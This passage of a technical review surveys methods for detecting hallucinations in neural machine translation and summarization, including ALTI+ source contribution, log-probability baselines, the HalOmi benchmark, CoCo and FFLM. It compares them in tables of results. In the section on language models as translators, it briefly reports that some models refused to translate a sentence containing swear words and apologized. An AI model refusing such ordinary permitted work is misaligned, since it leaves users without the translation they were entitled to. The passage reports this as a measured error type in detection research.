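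Earlier studies reported hallucination rates of 0.2% to 2%, and the researchers expected a rate near the lower end. At 0.2%, a random sample of 3,415 translations would contain about seven hallucinations. So they ran ten existing detection methods and selected translations that each method rated as suspicious, including its 250 worst and a sample from its worst 5,000. The methods ranged from quality estimates and measures of the model's uncertainty to simple rules, such as flagging a translation that appears for several different sources. Professional translators then labelled the 3,415 selected translations.

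Although these translations were selected as suspicious, 2,048 of them (60%) were correct. Guerreiro and colleagues counted 294 hallucinations: 118 fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillatory. Dale and colleagues counted 323 in the same data. Both groups counted the same number of correct translations, so they differ only on whether 29 faulty ones are hallucinations or lesser errors.

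The dataset includes only hallucinations that at least one of the ten methods flagged. ALTI+ was not one of the ten, so hallucinations that only ALTI+ would have found may be missing. The sound translations include many false alarms from those ten methods, which could put the older methods at a disadvantage when researchers compare them with a new one.

The best of the ten that did not need a human reference translation was also one of the simplest. *Sequence log-probability* is the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens of its own translation:

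(1/L) Σₖ log p(yₖ | y₁ … yₖ₋₁, x)

Here L is the number of output tokens and x is the source. This score assumes that a model is less confident when it hallucinates. More specialized methods did worse. For example, almost all the translations with unusually heavy attention to the source's end marker were correct. Sequence log-probability therefore became the baseline for source contribution to beat.

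### What ALTI+ detected

Dale and colleagues were the first to test source contribution on natural hallucinations. They ran ALTI+ on the model that had produced the translations and compared its sentence score with sequence log-probability and with several external models that read the source and the translation:

- *COMET-QE* estimates translation quality without a reference translation.
- *LaBSE* converts each sentence into a vector and measures how similar the two vectors are. Its developers trained it to pick the right translation from a set of alternatives.
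- *XNLI* here means a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Dale and colleagues multiplied its probabilities for the two directions, source to translation and translation to source.

| Detector | All hallucinations: AUC | All hallucinations: precision at 90% recall | Fully detached: AUC | Fully detached: precision at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.830 | 13.9% | 0.935 | 31.0% |
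| ALTI+ | 0.849 | 12.5% | 0.987 | 67.4% |
| COMET-QE | 0.702 | 14.2% | 0.661 | 6.0% |
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 25.9% | 0.985 | 70.3% |
| XNLI | 0.909 | 24.1% | 0.987 | 60.4% |

For fully detached hallucinations, ALTI+ more than doubled the precision of sequence log-probability and came close to LaBSE, which needed billions of training sentences. Flagging every translation in the dataset would give a precision of about 3.5%, based on the original count of 118 such hallucinations.

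ALTI+ did much worse when all hallucinations were counted. Its precision was only 12.5%, compared with 9.5% for flagging everything. Its AUC was slightly higher than that of sequence log-probability, but its precision at 90% recall was lower. The two measures can rank the methods differently because AUC covers every threshold, while a recall of 90% requires a threshold loose enough to catch most of the difficult cases.

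COMET-QE did worst because it could not separate hallucinations from milder errors. Dale and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which contained few very bad translations. A general quality measure is therefore not necessarily a good hallucination detector.

When Vasileva and Sim later extracted 380 items from the dataset's three hallucination categories, they found that the English sentence in 104 of them was "The staff were very friendly and helpful." They thought the data looked synthetic. The repetition may be natural, because translation models sometimes give the same stock sentence for unrelated sources, and one of the ten selection methods was designed to find such cases. Some of the 380 items may also be duplicates, because the total exceeds both published counts of hallucinations. Still, if this sentence makes up much of the fully detached category, the AUC of 0.987 for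 that category partly measures how well ALTI+ recognizes a single sentence that one model repeats.

### Why partial hallucinations are harder

In their study of optimal transport, the attention-based method described in the previous section, Guerreiro and colleagues measured how well each detector distinguished each type of hallucination from other translations. The table gives the AUC.

| Detector | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
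|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI+ | 0.982 | 0.738 | 0.714 |
| Sequence log-probability | 0.956 | 0.802 | 0.711 |
| Attention transport (Wass-Combo) | 0.966 | 0.789 | 0.857 |
| LaBSE | 0.989 | 0.897 | 0.846 |

ALTI+ drops sharply outside the first column, probably because of the averaging described in the previous section. Suppose grounded words have a source share of 0.6 and detached words a share of 0.3. A ten-word translation then scores 0.60 if every word is grounded, 0.57 if one is detached, 0.48 if four are, and 0.30 if all ten are. One detached word lowers the score by only 0.03, and sound translations differ from each other by more than that. In the English-to-Spanish examples that Dale and colleagues published with HalOmi, translations without hallucinated words scored between 0.52 and 0.69.

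Dale and colleagues found that the scores of strongly detached translations formed two clusters, one near the fully detached hallucinations and one near ordinary errors. They did not establish what separates the clusters, but suggested that it may be the proportion of hallucinated words.

Averaging may not be the only reason. In one strongly detached example, the model translated the German name of the Greens/European Free Alliance, a group in the European Parliament, as "Independence and Democracy Group" and then gave details of that group's members. The translation names the wrong group, but the source evidently led the model to write about a parliamentary group, so the translation's source contribution could be fairly high.

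Oscillatory hallucinations can also draw on the source. For example, the German phrase "in Design und Formgebung" (in design and styling) became "in design and design". Because the repeated word has a basis in the German, there is little reason to expect an unusually low source share. Attention transport did better on this type, partly because it compares a translation with others of similar length, and repetition often makes a translation too long for its source.

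Both methods can miss a fully detached output that copies the source. Guerreiro and colleagues found that attention looks normal in such cases because the model moves through the sentence word by word. Source contribution would probably look normal too, since the model is using the source heavily. A check for identical text would catch these copies.

### Replacing flagged translations

Source contribution can also help choose a replacement for a suspicious translation. In *detect-then-rewrite*, a system flags a translation, generates several alternatives and keeps the one that scores best. Dale and colleagues generated alternatives by switching off random parts of the network during translation, and tried ALTI+, COMET-QE and LaBSE for choosing among them.

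Three annotators then judged the results for 200 source sentences. More than half of the original translations were hallucinations, and 20% were correct. All three methods reduced hallucinations by a factor of about 2.5 to 3, with no significant difference between ALTI+ and COMET-QE. The share of correct translations rose to 49% with ALTI+, 54% with COMET-QE and 56% with LaBSE. ALTI+ could help the system avoid the worst translations without another model, but it was less useful for choosing between fairly good ones.

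### Patterns of contribution

*Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations* found no drop in the source's total share in its experiments with damaged source sentences, so its detector for natural hallucinations ignored the total. The detector instead used how much the first and last source tokens contributed, and *staticity*, which measures how little the contributions change from one output segment to the next. The researchers trained a very small classifier on about 1,000 translations of damaged and undamaged sentences. They then tested it on translations of ordinary text, using talks translated from English into Chinese and European Union legislation translated from German into English.

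Bilingual annotators labelled 111 of the 408 Chinese translations and 189 of the 423 English ones as detached hallucinations. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.965 for English to Chinese and 0.914 for German to English. A version that used attention weights instead of layerwise relevance propagation reached 0.686 and 0.701. Leaving out staticity lowered the full classifier's AUC by about 17 points for English to Chinese and 15 points for German to English.

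These results support the idea that contributions contain information about hallucinations, but not the narrower claim that the source's total share must be low. They also show that sequence log-probability, the strong baseline in Guerreiro and colleagues' dataset, can fail. A similar score based on the model's probabilities had an AUC of 0.498 for English to Chinese and 0.377 for German to English, which is worse than guessing. The model could be unsure of a faithful translation with rare words and confident in a hallucination made of common ones.

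The two test sets contained far more hallucinations than ordinary output does. In a smaller trial, the researchers translated 10,000 English news sentences into Chinese and inspected the 20 translations that each detector rated most suspicious. Of the 20 chosen by the contribution-based classifier, 45% were hallucinations. Requiring an external model to flag the same translation raised precision to between 83% and 89%, but each combination flagged only about ten translations. The researchers did not measure how many hallucinations these combinations missed.

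### HalOmi: 18 translation directions

The German–English dataset came from one model and one language pair. Dale and colleagues created HalOmi to test whether the findings held more widely. A 600-million-parameter version of NLLB, an encoder-decoder model for about 200 languages, produced all of HalOmi's translations. They cover both directions between English and eight other languages: Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian, Spanish, Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. They also cover both directions between Spanish and Yoruba, a pair for which the model had no direct training examples.

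The source texts were clean sentences from a standard test collection and, for some translation directions, noisier user comments, mostly from Wikipedia discussion pages. Dale and colleagues selected some translations at random, some by sampling that favored suspicious ones, and some because existing detectors, this time including ALTI+, rated them worst.

Two professional translators worked on each language. They first had to pass a test with 15 translations and a pass mark of 96%. One annotator then marked the hallucinated words in the translation and the omitted words in the source, and the other reviewed the work. Each translation received one of four grades:

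- no hallucination;
- a word-level hallucination of one or two words;
- a partial hallucination of at least three words;
- a full hallucination, covering everything except perhaps one or two words.

Omissions had the same grades. After the removal of garbled text and annotation mistakes, each direction had between 144 and 197 translations.

Dale and colleagues scored detectors with an extension of AUC. It measures how often, in pairs of translations with different grades, a detector rates the more serious case as more suspicious. Guessing gives 0.5, as with ordinary AUC, but to score well, a detector must also rank full hallucinations above partial ones and partial ones above single-word ones.

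On this measure, sequence log-probability averaged 0.79 and ALTI+ averaged 0.74. Sequence log-probability also scored higher for German to English alone, with 0.90 against 0.80 for ALTI+, according to the scores listed in *OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024), so the language pair does not explain the difference from the earlier result. A more likely reason is that HalOmi counts small and partial hallucinations, which averaging tends to hide. The HalOmi results are consistent with the finding that ALTI+ detects fully detached translations well, but they show that it is not the better detector for hallucinations of all sizes.

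Scores for single directions vary widely. ALTI+ reached 0.97 for English to German but only 0.36 for English to Russian, where the hallucinated translations tended to have a higher source share than the sound ones. Some directions had as few as about five translations with hallucinations (3%), so a few unusual cases can change a score considerably, and the averages are more informative.

Attention transport did badly, with an average AUC of 0.53, compared with 0.87 in Guerreiro and colleagues' own test. Dale and colleagues' version of the method came within about two points of the original results on the German–English dataset, so a faulty copy of the method was not the cause. NLLB's heavy attention to the end-of-sentence token explains at most part of the drop, because no variant that left this token out scored above 0.55.

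### Natural and induced hallucinations compared

HalOmi also let researchers check whether tests on induced hallucinations are a good substitute for tests on natural ones. Dale and colleagues multiplied the output of every cross-attention layer by 0.3, which made the model hallucinate more often while still producing fluent output. Annotators labelled the new translations under the same rules.

| Detector | Natural hallucinations | Induced hallucinations |
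|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| ALTI+ | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Attention transport | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| COMET-QE | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| LaBSE | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| XNLI | 0.67 | 0.63 |

ALTI+ was the best of these detectors on the induced hallucinations but ranked behind three others on the natural ones. When Dale and colleagues matched the two sets for severity, text type and language direction, ALTI+ still did better than sequence log-probability on the induced hallucinations and worse on the natural ones, so differences in the mix of cases did not cause the reversal.

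The kind of interference plausibly explains this. Weakening cross-attention directly reduces how much of the source reaches the decoder, which is what ALTI+ measures, so the test favoured ALTI+.

Training on artificial cases is less clearly a problem than testing on them. The small classifier in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations* was trained on damaged sentences but still worked on natural hallucinations, and this result is credible because the test used natural text.

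### Where contributions do better

External models need to have been trained on enough text in both languages. Huang and colleagues' list shows how much this matters. The table averages hallucination detection scores separately for HalOmi's ten translation directions with plentiful training data, its six with little, and the two between Spanish and Yoruba.

| Detector | High-resource | Low-resource | Spanish–Yoruba |
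|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| ALTI+ | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| LaBSE | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| BLASER-QE | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| OTTAWA | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

ALTI+ lost less performance than the other methods when training data was scarce. It scored slightly higher than sequence log-probability and LaBSE in the low-resource directions, and it had the highest average between Spanish and Yoruba, though that average covers only two directions. XNLI fell close to chance for low-resource languages. The exception among external models was BLASER-QE, which uses sentence vectors for many languages and was tuned on about 123,000 translations that people had rated for quality. Such a model is the better choice for the languages it covers.

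OTTAWA, Huang and colleagues' own detector, also uses optimal transport, but it matches words in the source with words in the translation rather than comparing attention patterns. It can assign words with no good match to an extra "null" position, and a translation with many such words is suspicious. Because OTTAWA compares the two texts, it tests directly whether the source supports the translation and needs no access to the translation model. Its accuracy depends on its word vectors, which are poor for some languages.

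Contributions have a clearer advantage in locating individual hallucinated words. Dale and colleagues used each word's source share for this task instead of the sentence average. Huang and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.78 for ALTI+ and 0.70 for log-probability. The difference was larger in high-resource directions, 0.87 against 0.73. This fits the explanation that averaging limits ALTI+ on partial hallucinations more than the contributions themselves do.

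The two signals also lead to different mistakes. Log-probability tends to be low at the beginning of a word or sentence, where many continuations are possible, while source contribution tends to be low at the end of a word. Combining them in a simple statistical model improved detection noticeably. Dale and colleagues also compared each word's log-probability with its log-probability when the model received an empty source. In high-resource directions, this comparison detected hallucinated words better than ordinary log-probability did.

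For omissions, the reversed measure ALTI-T scored 0.77 at sentence level, well above the 0.56 of sequence log-probability. OTTAWA did slightly better, at 0.79, and attention transport, which had failed on hallucinations, scored 0.70. Part of ALTI-T's success may come from length, because its score for a whole sentence differs from the ordinary ALTI+ score only in accounting for length. Huang and colleagues note that many omissions in HalOmi are translations that stopped too early. Neither study compared ALTI-T with the length ratio alone, so it is unclear how much the contributions add.

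At word level, ALTI+ and log-probability both scored 0.78 for finding omitted source words. Dale and colleagues calculated the log-probability of each source word given the translation by running the model in reverse.

### Does a separate detector read the source?

An external detector that compares a sentence with its translation might learn to recognize odd English and ignore the source. In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) tested for this in Sinhala-to-English translation, which HalOmi does not cover.

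They introduced errors into correct English translations. Their program replaced names, changed numbers, substituted antonyms, swapped subjects with objects, or had a translation model rewrite the English loosely. This produced 45,000 sentence pairs. They trained a language model on part of this set to read the Sinhala and English together and mark the wrong English words. On test sentences it had not seen, the detector reached a sentence-level AUC of 0.970.

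Since all the errors came from changes to the English, the researchers removed the Sinhala source and ran the detector again. The AUC fell to 0.51, and it was 0.54 when they replaced each source with a different Sinhala sentence of similar length. With a mismatched source, every English sentence is ungrounded, so a detector that reads the source should flag them all and lose its ability to rank them. The detector did so, flagging 100% of faithful translations when they were paired with another source, compared with 4.5% when they were paired with their own.

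A second detector, trained without any Sinhala, still reached an AUC of 0.850. Artificial errors evidently leave traces in the English. High scores on such data partly reflect those traces, which is another way that testing on induced errors can overstate a detector's performance.

The control shows that the detector used the source, but it doesn't measure whether the translation model did. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke also ran the detector on 1,485 sentences from each of eight translation systems, and it flagged between 51 and 433 translations per system. Nobody labelled these translations, so the number of real hallucinations among them is unknown.

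### Language models as translators

Large language models make different mistakes from the systems that produced the German–English dataset and HalOmi. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* found that these models' hallucinations were mostly output in the wrong language, extra text and failed attempts to translate. In Vasileva and Sim's more recent study of a commercial translation service, some models refused to translate a sentence with swear words and apologized instead. Others put "Certainly!" or an announcement of the translation before the text, or explained why "1/3" needed no translation. The hardest cases to detect were short, fluent additions, such as the mention of North Korea described earlier.

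Evidence from older systems gives reason to doubt that an average source share would find many of these. Swear words in the source trigger a refusal, so the source may contribute a lot to it even though it is not a translation. In the North Korea example, only two of the 20 Dutch words were additions. If those two had a source share of 0.2 and the others 0.6, the average would fall only from 0.60 to 0.56. Measuring the source's contribution to each word would be more likely to find such additions, although knowledge from training could still make them hard to interpret.

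Vasileva and Sim wanted a check that could run after translation, when the translation model's internal values are no longer available, so they did not test a contribution measure. One of their detectors was a quality-estimation model they trained further on artificial examples of extra text. The other, CheckAlign, used a word aligner and flagged any run of two or more translated words without a counterpart in the source. They describe the aligner as a substitute for attention weights and name ALTI+ and attention transport as inspirations.

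CheckAlign found all 54 cases of unwanted text in recent language-model translations from a public evaluation, with 89% precision. The quality model found 80% of them, with 86% precision. Most of the unwanted text consisted of refusals and explanations.

Small additions were much harder to detect. Of 197 English-to-Italian translations, 22 contained one. CheckAlign found 17 of them, a recall of 77%, but also flagged 59 translations that the annotators had not marked, so its precision was 22%. The five it missed were all single words, which its two-word rule excludes. The quality model had no false alarms but found only 18% of the additions. LaBSE, one of the best detectors on the German–English dataset, was inadequate for small additions in initial experiments, because a sentence with one extra phrase still has nearly the same overall meaning.

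Adding words is sometimes good translation. When one model translated "Al's was around the corner" into Italian, it added the word for "shop", which the English leaves implicit. Another wrote out "NSW" as "New South Wales". A human translator might do the same, and a detector that looks only for words without a counterpart in the source can't distinguish these additions from invented ones.

All the detection scores for contribution measures above come from encoder-decoder models. Dale and colleagues wrote that an ideal benchmark would also include decoder-only models, and acknowledged that HalOmi does not. Zaranis and colleagues calculated contributions in decoder-only translators, and their example of a model copying from its prompt shows that the values can reveal a failure, but one example does not provide a detection rate. It remains uncertain how well a contribution measure would separate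 hallucinated from sound translations by a large language model. The encoder-decoder results are a poor basis for predicting this because both the architecture and the typical errors are different.

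## Does the idea work for summaries?

Measures of reliance on the source have been much worse at detecting errors in summaries than at detecting translations detached from their source. A sound translation draws on nearly all of its source, so a translation that uses little of it is probably wrong. A summary leaves out most of the document, condenses the rest and may state things the document only implies. A model can therefore rely heavily on the right passage and still misstate it.

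### Failure to read and misuse of what was read

*Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a word that did not come from the source. A news article reported that Tiger Woods had completed 11 holes of practice at Augusta National on Monday. The summary read "The American completed 11 holes of practice at Augusta on Monday." "American" is true but ungrounded, because the article did not mention Woods's nationality. The model probably added it because of patterns learned in training.

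*Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (Xu and Durrett, 2021) describes an error with a different origin. In the source article, the rider Charlotte Dujardin said that the next Olympics would be the last for Valegro, the horse with which she had won Olympic dressage gold. The model's summary said that Dujardin would retire. Neither of the two relevant sentences in the article made the model's wording likely on its own, but the two together did. The model had evidently used the right passages but attributed the horse's retirement to the rider.

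Onyshchuk and colleagues call these failures "retrieval failure" and "content misuse". A measure of source reliance might pick out the word "American", at least if it scores each word separately. It has little chance of finding the error about Dujardin, because the model was relying on the source when it made that error.

Summarization researchers more often classify errors by the text than by how the model produced it. An *intrinsic* error misrepresents something in the source, while an *extrinsic* error adds something that readers can't confirm from the source. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) estimated the share of extrinsic errors in two standard collections of news summaries at about 50% in CNN/DailyMail, where summaries have several sentences and stay close to the article's wording, and 70% in XSum, where each summary is one heavily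 reworded sentence.

These figures don't show how often models failed to read the source. Tang and colleagues' examples of extrinsic errors include a summary saying that a "magnitude-7.5 earthquake" had halted shale gas drilling in Lancashire. If the article mentioned an earthquake but not that magnitude, the source would have prompted the addition, and the source's contribution could be high. The labels are also unreliable. Two groups annotated summaries by the same model, and one found mostly intrinsic errors while the other found more extrinsic ones.

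In question answering, too, a model can use the right source and still answer incorrectly. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognize from a model's internal values whether an answer came mainly from the supplied text or from memory. Using the wrong source raised error rates by up to 70%, but models still made mistakes when they used the right one.

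### From translation to AggreFact

Onyshchuk and colleagues tested whether the attention-based method from translation also works for summaries. They began with the German-to-English translations described earlier. The table shows the AUC of three detectors that combine attention scores from all six decoder layers.

| Detector | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
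| Distance from uniform attention | 0.937 | 0.629 | 0.568 |
| Distance from attention in good translations | 0.801 | 0.770 | 0.790 |
| Routing consistency | 0.957 | 0.672 | 0.508 |

*Routing consistency* measures how often the same source token receives the most attention as the translation proceeds. The most-attended token tended to stay the same throughout fully detached translations but changed among many tokens in correct ones.

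The first and third detectors became much weaker when the translation kept some connection to the source. Onyshchuk and colleagues take this to mean that attention can show when a model has disengaged from the source but can't show subtler failures. However, the second detector did almost equally well on all three types, which complicates that interpretation. Attention in partly detached and repetitive translations was unusual in some way, even when it was no more concentrated than normal.

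Onyshchuk and colleagues tested the idea on summaries from *AggreFact*, a benchmark that Tang and colleagues assembled from nine existing collections of summaries with human judgments of factual consistency. The test covered 558 summaries from CNN/DailyMail and 558 from XSum, all written by fairly recent models. The researchers calculated attention with T5-base, a small encoder-decoder model, and with the larger Flan-T5-large. They compared the results with MiniCheck, a *verifier* (a separate model that judges whether a source supports a statement). The table gives balanced accuracy.

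| Detector | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in T5-base | 57.2% | 57.6% | 57.4% |
| Attention in Flan-T5-large | 55.6% | 61.4% | 58.5% |
| MiniCheck | 69.9% | 74.3% | 72.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The attention detector was only slightly better than guessing and scored almost 15 points below the verifier. Onyshchuk and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the attention features of CNN/DailyMail summaries and applied it to XSum. Its balanced accuracy was 44.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the pattern it had learned from CNN/DailyMail was slightly misleading on XSum.

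AggreFact is a hard benchmark for other methods too. Tang and colleagues tested four ways of asking an early version of ChatGPT to judge the summaries written by recent models. These scored 52.5% to 56.3% on CNN/DailyMail and 54.9% to 62.7% on XSum. The best specialized method scored about 70% on each collection, but it was a different method for each.

The detector was about as weak on summaries, where its balanced accuracy was 57.4%, as on partly detached translations, where its AUC was 0.629. If the scores of sound and faulty items both follow bell curves of equal width, that AUC corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 59% at the best threshold. Onyshchuk and colleagues rank summary errors as harder to detect than partly detached translations because 57.4% is lower than 0.629, but balanced accuracy and AUC are different measures.

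### Weaknesses of the test

Researchers normally choose a detector's threshold on one set of examples and test it on another, as Tang and colleagues did. Onyshchuk and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on the test summaries and reported the result for the best one, which makes the detector look better than it would be in use.

This matters most for CNN/DailyMail, where only about 57 of the 558 summaries were unfaithful. With so few, some threshold will usually seem to work by luck. A standard statistical approximation suggests that a score unrelated to faithfulness would average about 54% under this procedure and reach 57.2% or more about one time in eight. So the CNN/DailyMail result is weak evidence that the detector works at all. Luck is a less likely explanation for the XSum result because unfaithful summaries are more common there.

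The test also differed from the translation experiment, which measured attention in the model that had written the output. The recent summaries in AggreFact came from three families of models, BART, PEGASUS and T5, and Onyshchuk and colleagues used T5-base to process all of them. For most summaries, then, the test measured T5-base's attention as it processed another model's words, which doesn't show what the original model used. A poor result could mean that attention is uninformative about summaries, or that a second model's attention is a poor substitute for the original model's.

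In a smaller experiment that avoided this problem, Onyshchuk and colleagues had T5-base summarize CNN/DailyMail articles. They compared summaries that shared many words with a human-written reference to those that shared few, and found that attention was equally concentrated in both groups at every layer. But word overlap with a reference is a poor guide to faithfulness, so this doesn't settle the question either.

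It is also unclear whether the detector treated concentrated or diffuse attention as suspicious. The paper's methods section says that low concentration, meaning attention spread evenly over the source, signals a possible hallucination. But in its translation results, average concentration was higher for hallucinated translations (0.296) than for correct ones (0.249), and the later discussion agrees with these results. The paper also suggests that unfaithful summaries in CNN/DailyMail may have more diffuse attention. If the direction differs between tasks, a rule from translation can't simply be applied to summaries.

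Onyshchuk and colleagues attribute the gap between their detector and MiniCheck to misuse of the source, which attention can't reveal. This is plausible, and the Dujardin example shows that such errors occur. If this explanation is right, their detector should find additions more often than misstatements, but they did not check whether it does.

### Attention recorded during writing

In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of using a second model's attention by recording the attention of language models as they summarized doctor–patient conversations and radiology reports. For each output token, their method averages attention over all layers and heads, sums it within each source sentence, and keeps the largest sum. A summary sentence's groundedness score is the average, or another combination, of its tokens' values. A low score means that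 attention was spread thinly over the source, which is the opposite of the pattern in detached translations.

According to one summary, the doctor had emphasized the need to investigate further. The conversation contained no such statement, and that sentence had the lowest groundedness score in the summary, 0.017.

Over many sentences, the results depended strongly on the model. The score had an AUC of 0.77 for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, which was further trained on medical data, but only 0.59 for the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. Yan and colleagues suggest that medical training makes attention more informative. Their comparison can't establish this, because the medical model was also built on a different base model.

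When the system withheld the 20% of HuatuoGPT's output with the lowest scores, the faithful share of the rest rose from 61.7% to 72.6%. If these percentages refer to sentences, about 16 of every 20 withheld sentences were unfaithful, but so were about 22 of the 80 that remained. The score was therefore useful for choosing which sentences a clinician should check first, but not for deciding which ones needed no check.

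*AgenticSum* (2026), another system for clinical summaries, also calculates the amount of attention from each passage of a summary to the source. It treats this only as a sign of reliance and separately prompts a language model to judge whether the source supports the passage. *Lookback Lens*, which the next section covers, trains a classifier on attention patterns instead of using a fixed formula.

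### What a summarizer can write without the document

A more direct way to find out whether a model needed its source is to take the source away. Xu and Durrett did this with BART, a pretrained encoder-decoder model, to separate words that came from the article from those that came from habit. For each token of a summary, they compared the full model's predictions with those of two others:

- the original BART language model, before any training on summaries, which received only the prefix;
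- the summarization model, which received the prefix but no article.

Xu and Durrett measured the difference between two sets of predictions by adding up the differences in probability over the whole vocabulary. The result ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 2 for predictions with nothing in common. If both models without the article came within 0.5 of the full model, they concluded that the token didn't depend much on the article.

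In XSum, this was true of 17.6% of the tokens. About half of them were prepositions and articles such as "the", but some were nouns or names. For 69.6% of tokens, neither model came close without the source article. The remaining tokens fell between these groups or matched only one of the two models.

A summary about the London mayoral election mentioned "Labour's Sadiq Khan". Once the prefix contained "Sadiq", both models predicted "Khan" without the article. The article did mention Khan, so the name was grounded, but a measure of source use would wrongly flag it as ungrounded.

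The same summary began with "David Cameron", and the model needed the article to predict "Cameron". When Xu and Durrett showed the model only the word "minister" from the article, the probability of "Cameron" rose from 0.01 to 0.90. "Minister" doesn't identify anyone, so the model must have combined it with the prefix and what it had learned about British politics. A word can therefore depend heavily on the source even when part of its content comes from parametric knowledge.

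Memorization makes the comparison harder to interpret. Xu and Durrett found that 512 of the 11,490 test articles in CNN/DailyMail (4.5%) also appeared in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages used to train language models. A model trained on an article and its summary may be able to reproduce the summary without the article. Its words would then seem independent of the source even if the source supported all of them.

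### Likelihood contrast

*Likelihood contrast* turns this comparison into a score. It is the log-probability of an output with the source minus its log-probability without the source. Bouke writes the average over the tokens of an output y as

gap(y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ [log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, c) − log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, ∅)]

where |y| is the number of tokens, c is the source and ∅ means that there is no source. The words stay the same in both calculations, so the model only has to score them and doesn't generate anything new. A low value is suspicious because it means that the source did little to make the words more likely.

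Suppose a model gives two words a probability of 0.6 each when it has the source. Without the source, the first word's probability falls to 0.02 and the second's to 0.5. Using natural logarithms, the contrast is log(0.6/0.02) = 3.4 for the first word and log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 for the second. Sequence log-probability, the baseline from the translation experiments, would treat the two words alike because it uses only the probability with the source.

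Unlike layerwise relevance propagation and ALTI+, contrast needs no access to a model's internal values. The model that scores the text can also be different from the model that wrote it. In that case, the contrast measures how informative the source is for the scoring model, which is only indirect evidence of whether the writing model used it.

A grounded word such as "Khan" after "Sadiq" has a contrast near zero. Averaging the contrast over a sentence reduces this problem if enough other words depend on the source, but it can also hide a single invented word.

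### CoCo: removing only the relevant text

Xie and colleagues applied the idea to summaries in a score called *CoCo*, short for Counterfactual Consistency. They did not remove the whole article, because they expected a summarization model with an empty input to give almost every word a probability near zero. Xu and Durrett found that the same kind of model worked well without an article, so the problem may depend on the details of the experiment.

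CoCo works in four steps:

1. Select the important words in the summary, such as nouns and verbs. Grammatical words are often easy to predict and would dominate the average.
2. Mask the parts of the article that are relevant to those words.
3. Have a summarization model calculate the probability of each selected word with the original article and with the masked one.
4. Average the differences.

With Y′ for the selected words, X for the article and X′ for its masked version, the score is

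CoCo = (1/|Y′|) Σ [p(yₜ | X, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − p(yₜ | X′, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

where the sum covers only the selected words. Unlike Bouke's formula, this one subtracts the probabilities themselves instead of their logarithms.

In the summary about Tiger Woods, masking lowered the probability of "Monday" by 0.63, "Augusta" by 0.41 and "American" by only 0.03, which correctly identified "American" as the ungrounded word.

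Xie and colleagues measured the Pearson correlation between CoCo scores and human ratings of factual consistency in three collections. The correlation is 1 if scores and ratings rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The table also shows the best of the older automatic measures they tested.

| Method | QAGS-CNN/DM (235 summaries) | QAGS-XSum (239) | SummEval (1,200) |
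|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo, masking relevant sentences | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| CoCo, masking the whole article | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Best older measure | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

CoCo was an improvement in 2021, and masking selected sentences generally helped a little. But even the best version had a low correlation on XSum. Heavy rewording probably makes it harder to tell a legitimate inference from an invention, since neither repeats the article's words.

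### FFLM: combining three changes in probability

Two years later, Jia, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model*, combined likelihood contrast with two related measures. Their score, *FFLM*, uses the general language model LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters and no special training on summaries. For an article X and a summary Y, it calculates:

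- Δ₁, the log-probability of the summary with the article minus its log-probability without it, which is the likelihood contrast;
- Δ₂, the log-probability of the article with the summary minus its log-probability without it;
- Δ₃, the log-probability of the summary with the article minus its log-probability when the model sees both the article and a copy of the summary beforehand.

Each is an average over tokens, with somewhat more weight on tokens that the model finds likely given the other text. The final score is a weighted sum:

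FFLM = αΔ₁ + βΔ₂ + δΔ₃, where α + β + δ = 1

Δ₃ is based on the idea that a copy of the summary should help less in predicting the summary if the article already contains the same information. If the summary includes something new, seeing it beforehand makes it much easier to predict, and Δ₃ becomes strongly negative.

Jia and colleagues tested FFLM on six collections in which people had marked summaries as consistent or inconsistent. Its balanced accuracy ranged from 58.9% to 84.4%, and it beat a 2023 version of ChatGPT on five of the six. The exception was a collection of XSum summaries, where FFLM also had its lowest accuracy.

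They also measured how well each part correlated with human ratings in five collections.

| Score | FRANK-CNN | QAGS-CNN/DM | SummEval | FRANK-XSum | QAGS-XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ₁ (likelihood contrast) | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Δ₂ | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Δ₃ | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| FFLM | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Δ₃ accounted for most of FFLM's success on the CNN/DailyMail collections. Likelihood contrast was weak there, and it did slightly better than Δ₃ only on QAGS-XSum. The strongest part of FFLM therefore measures how much information the summary adds to the article, which is closer to a test of support than of use.

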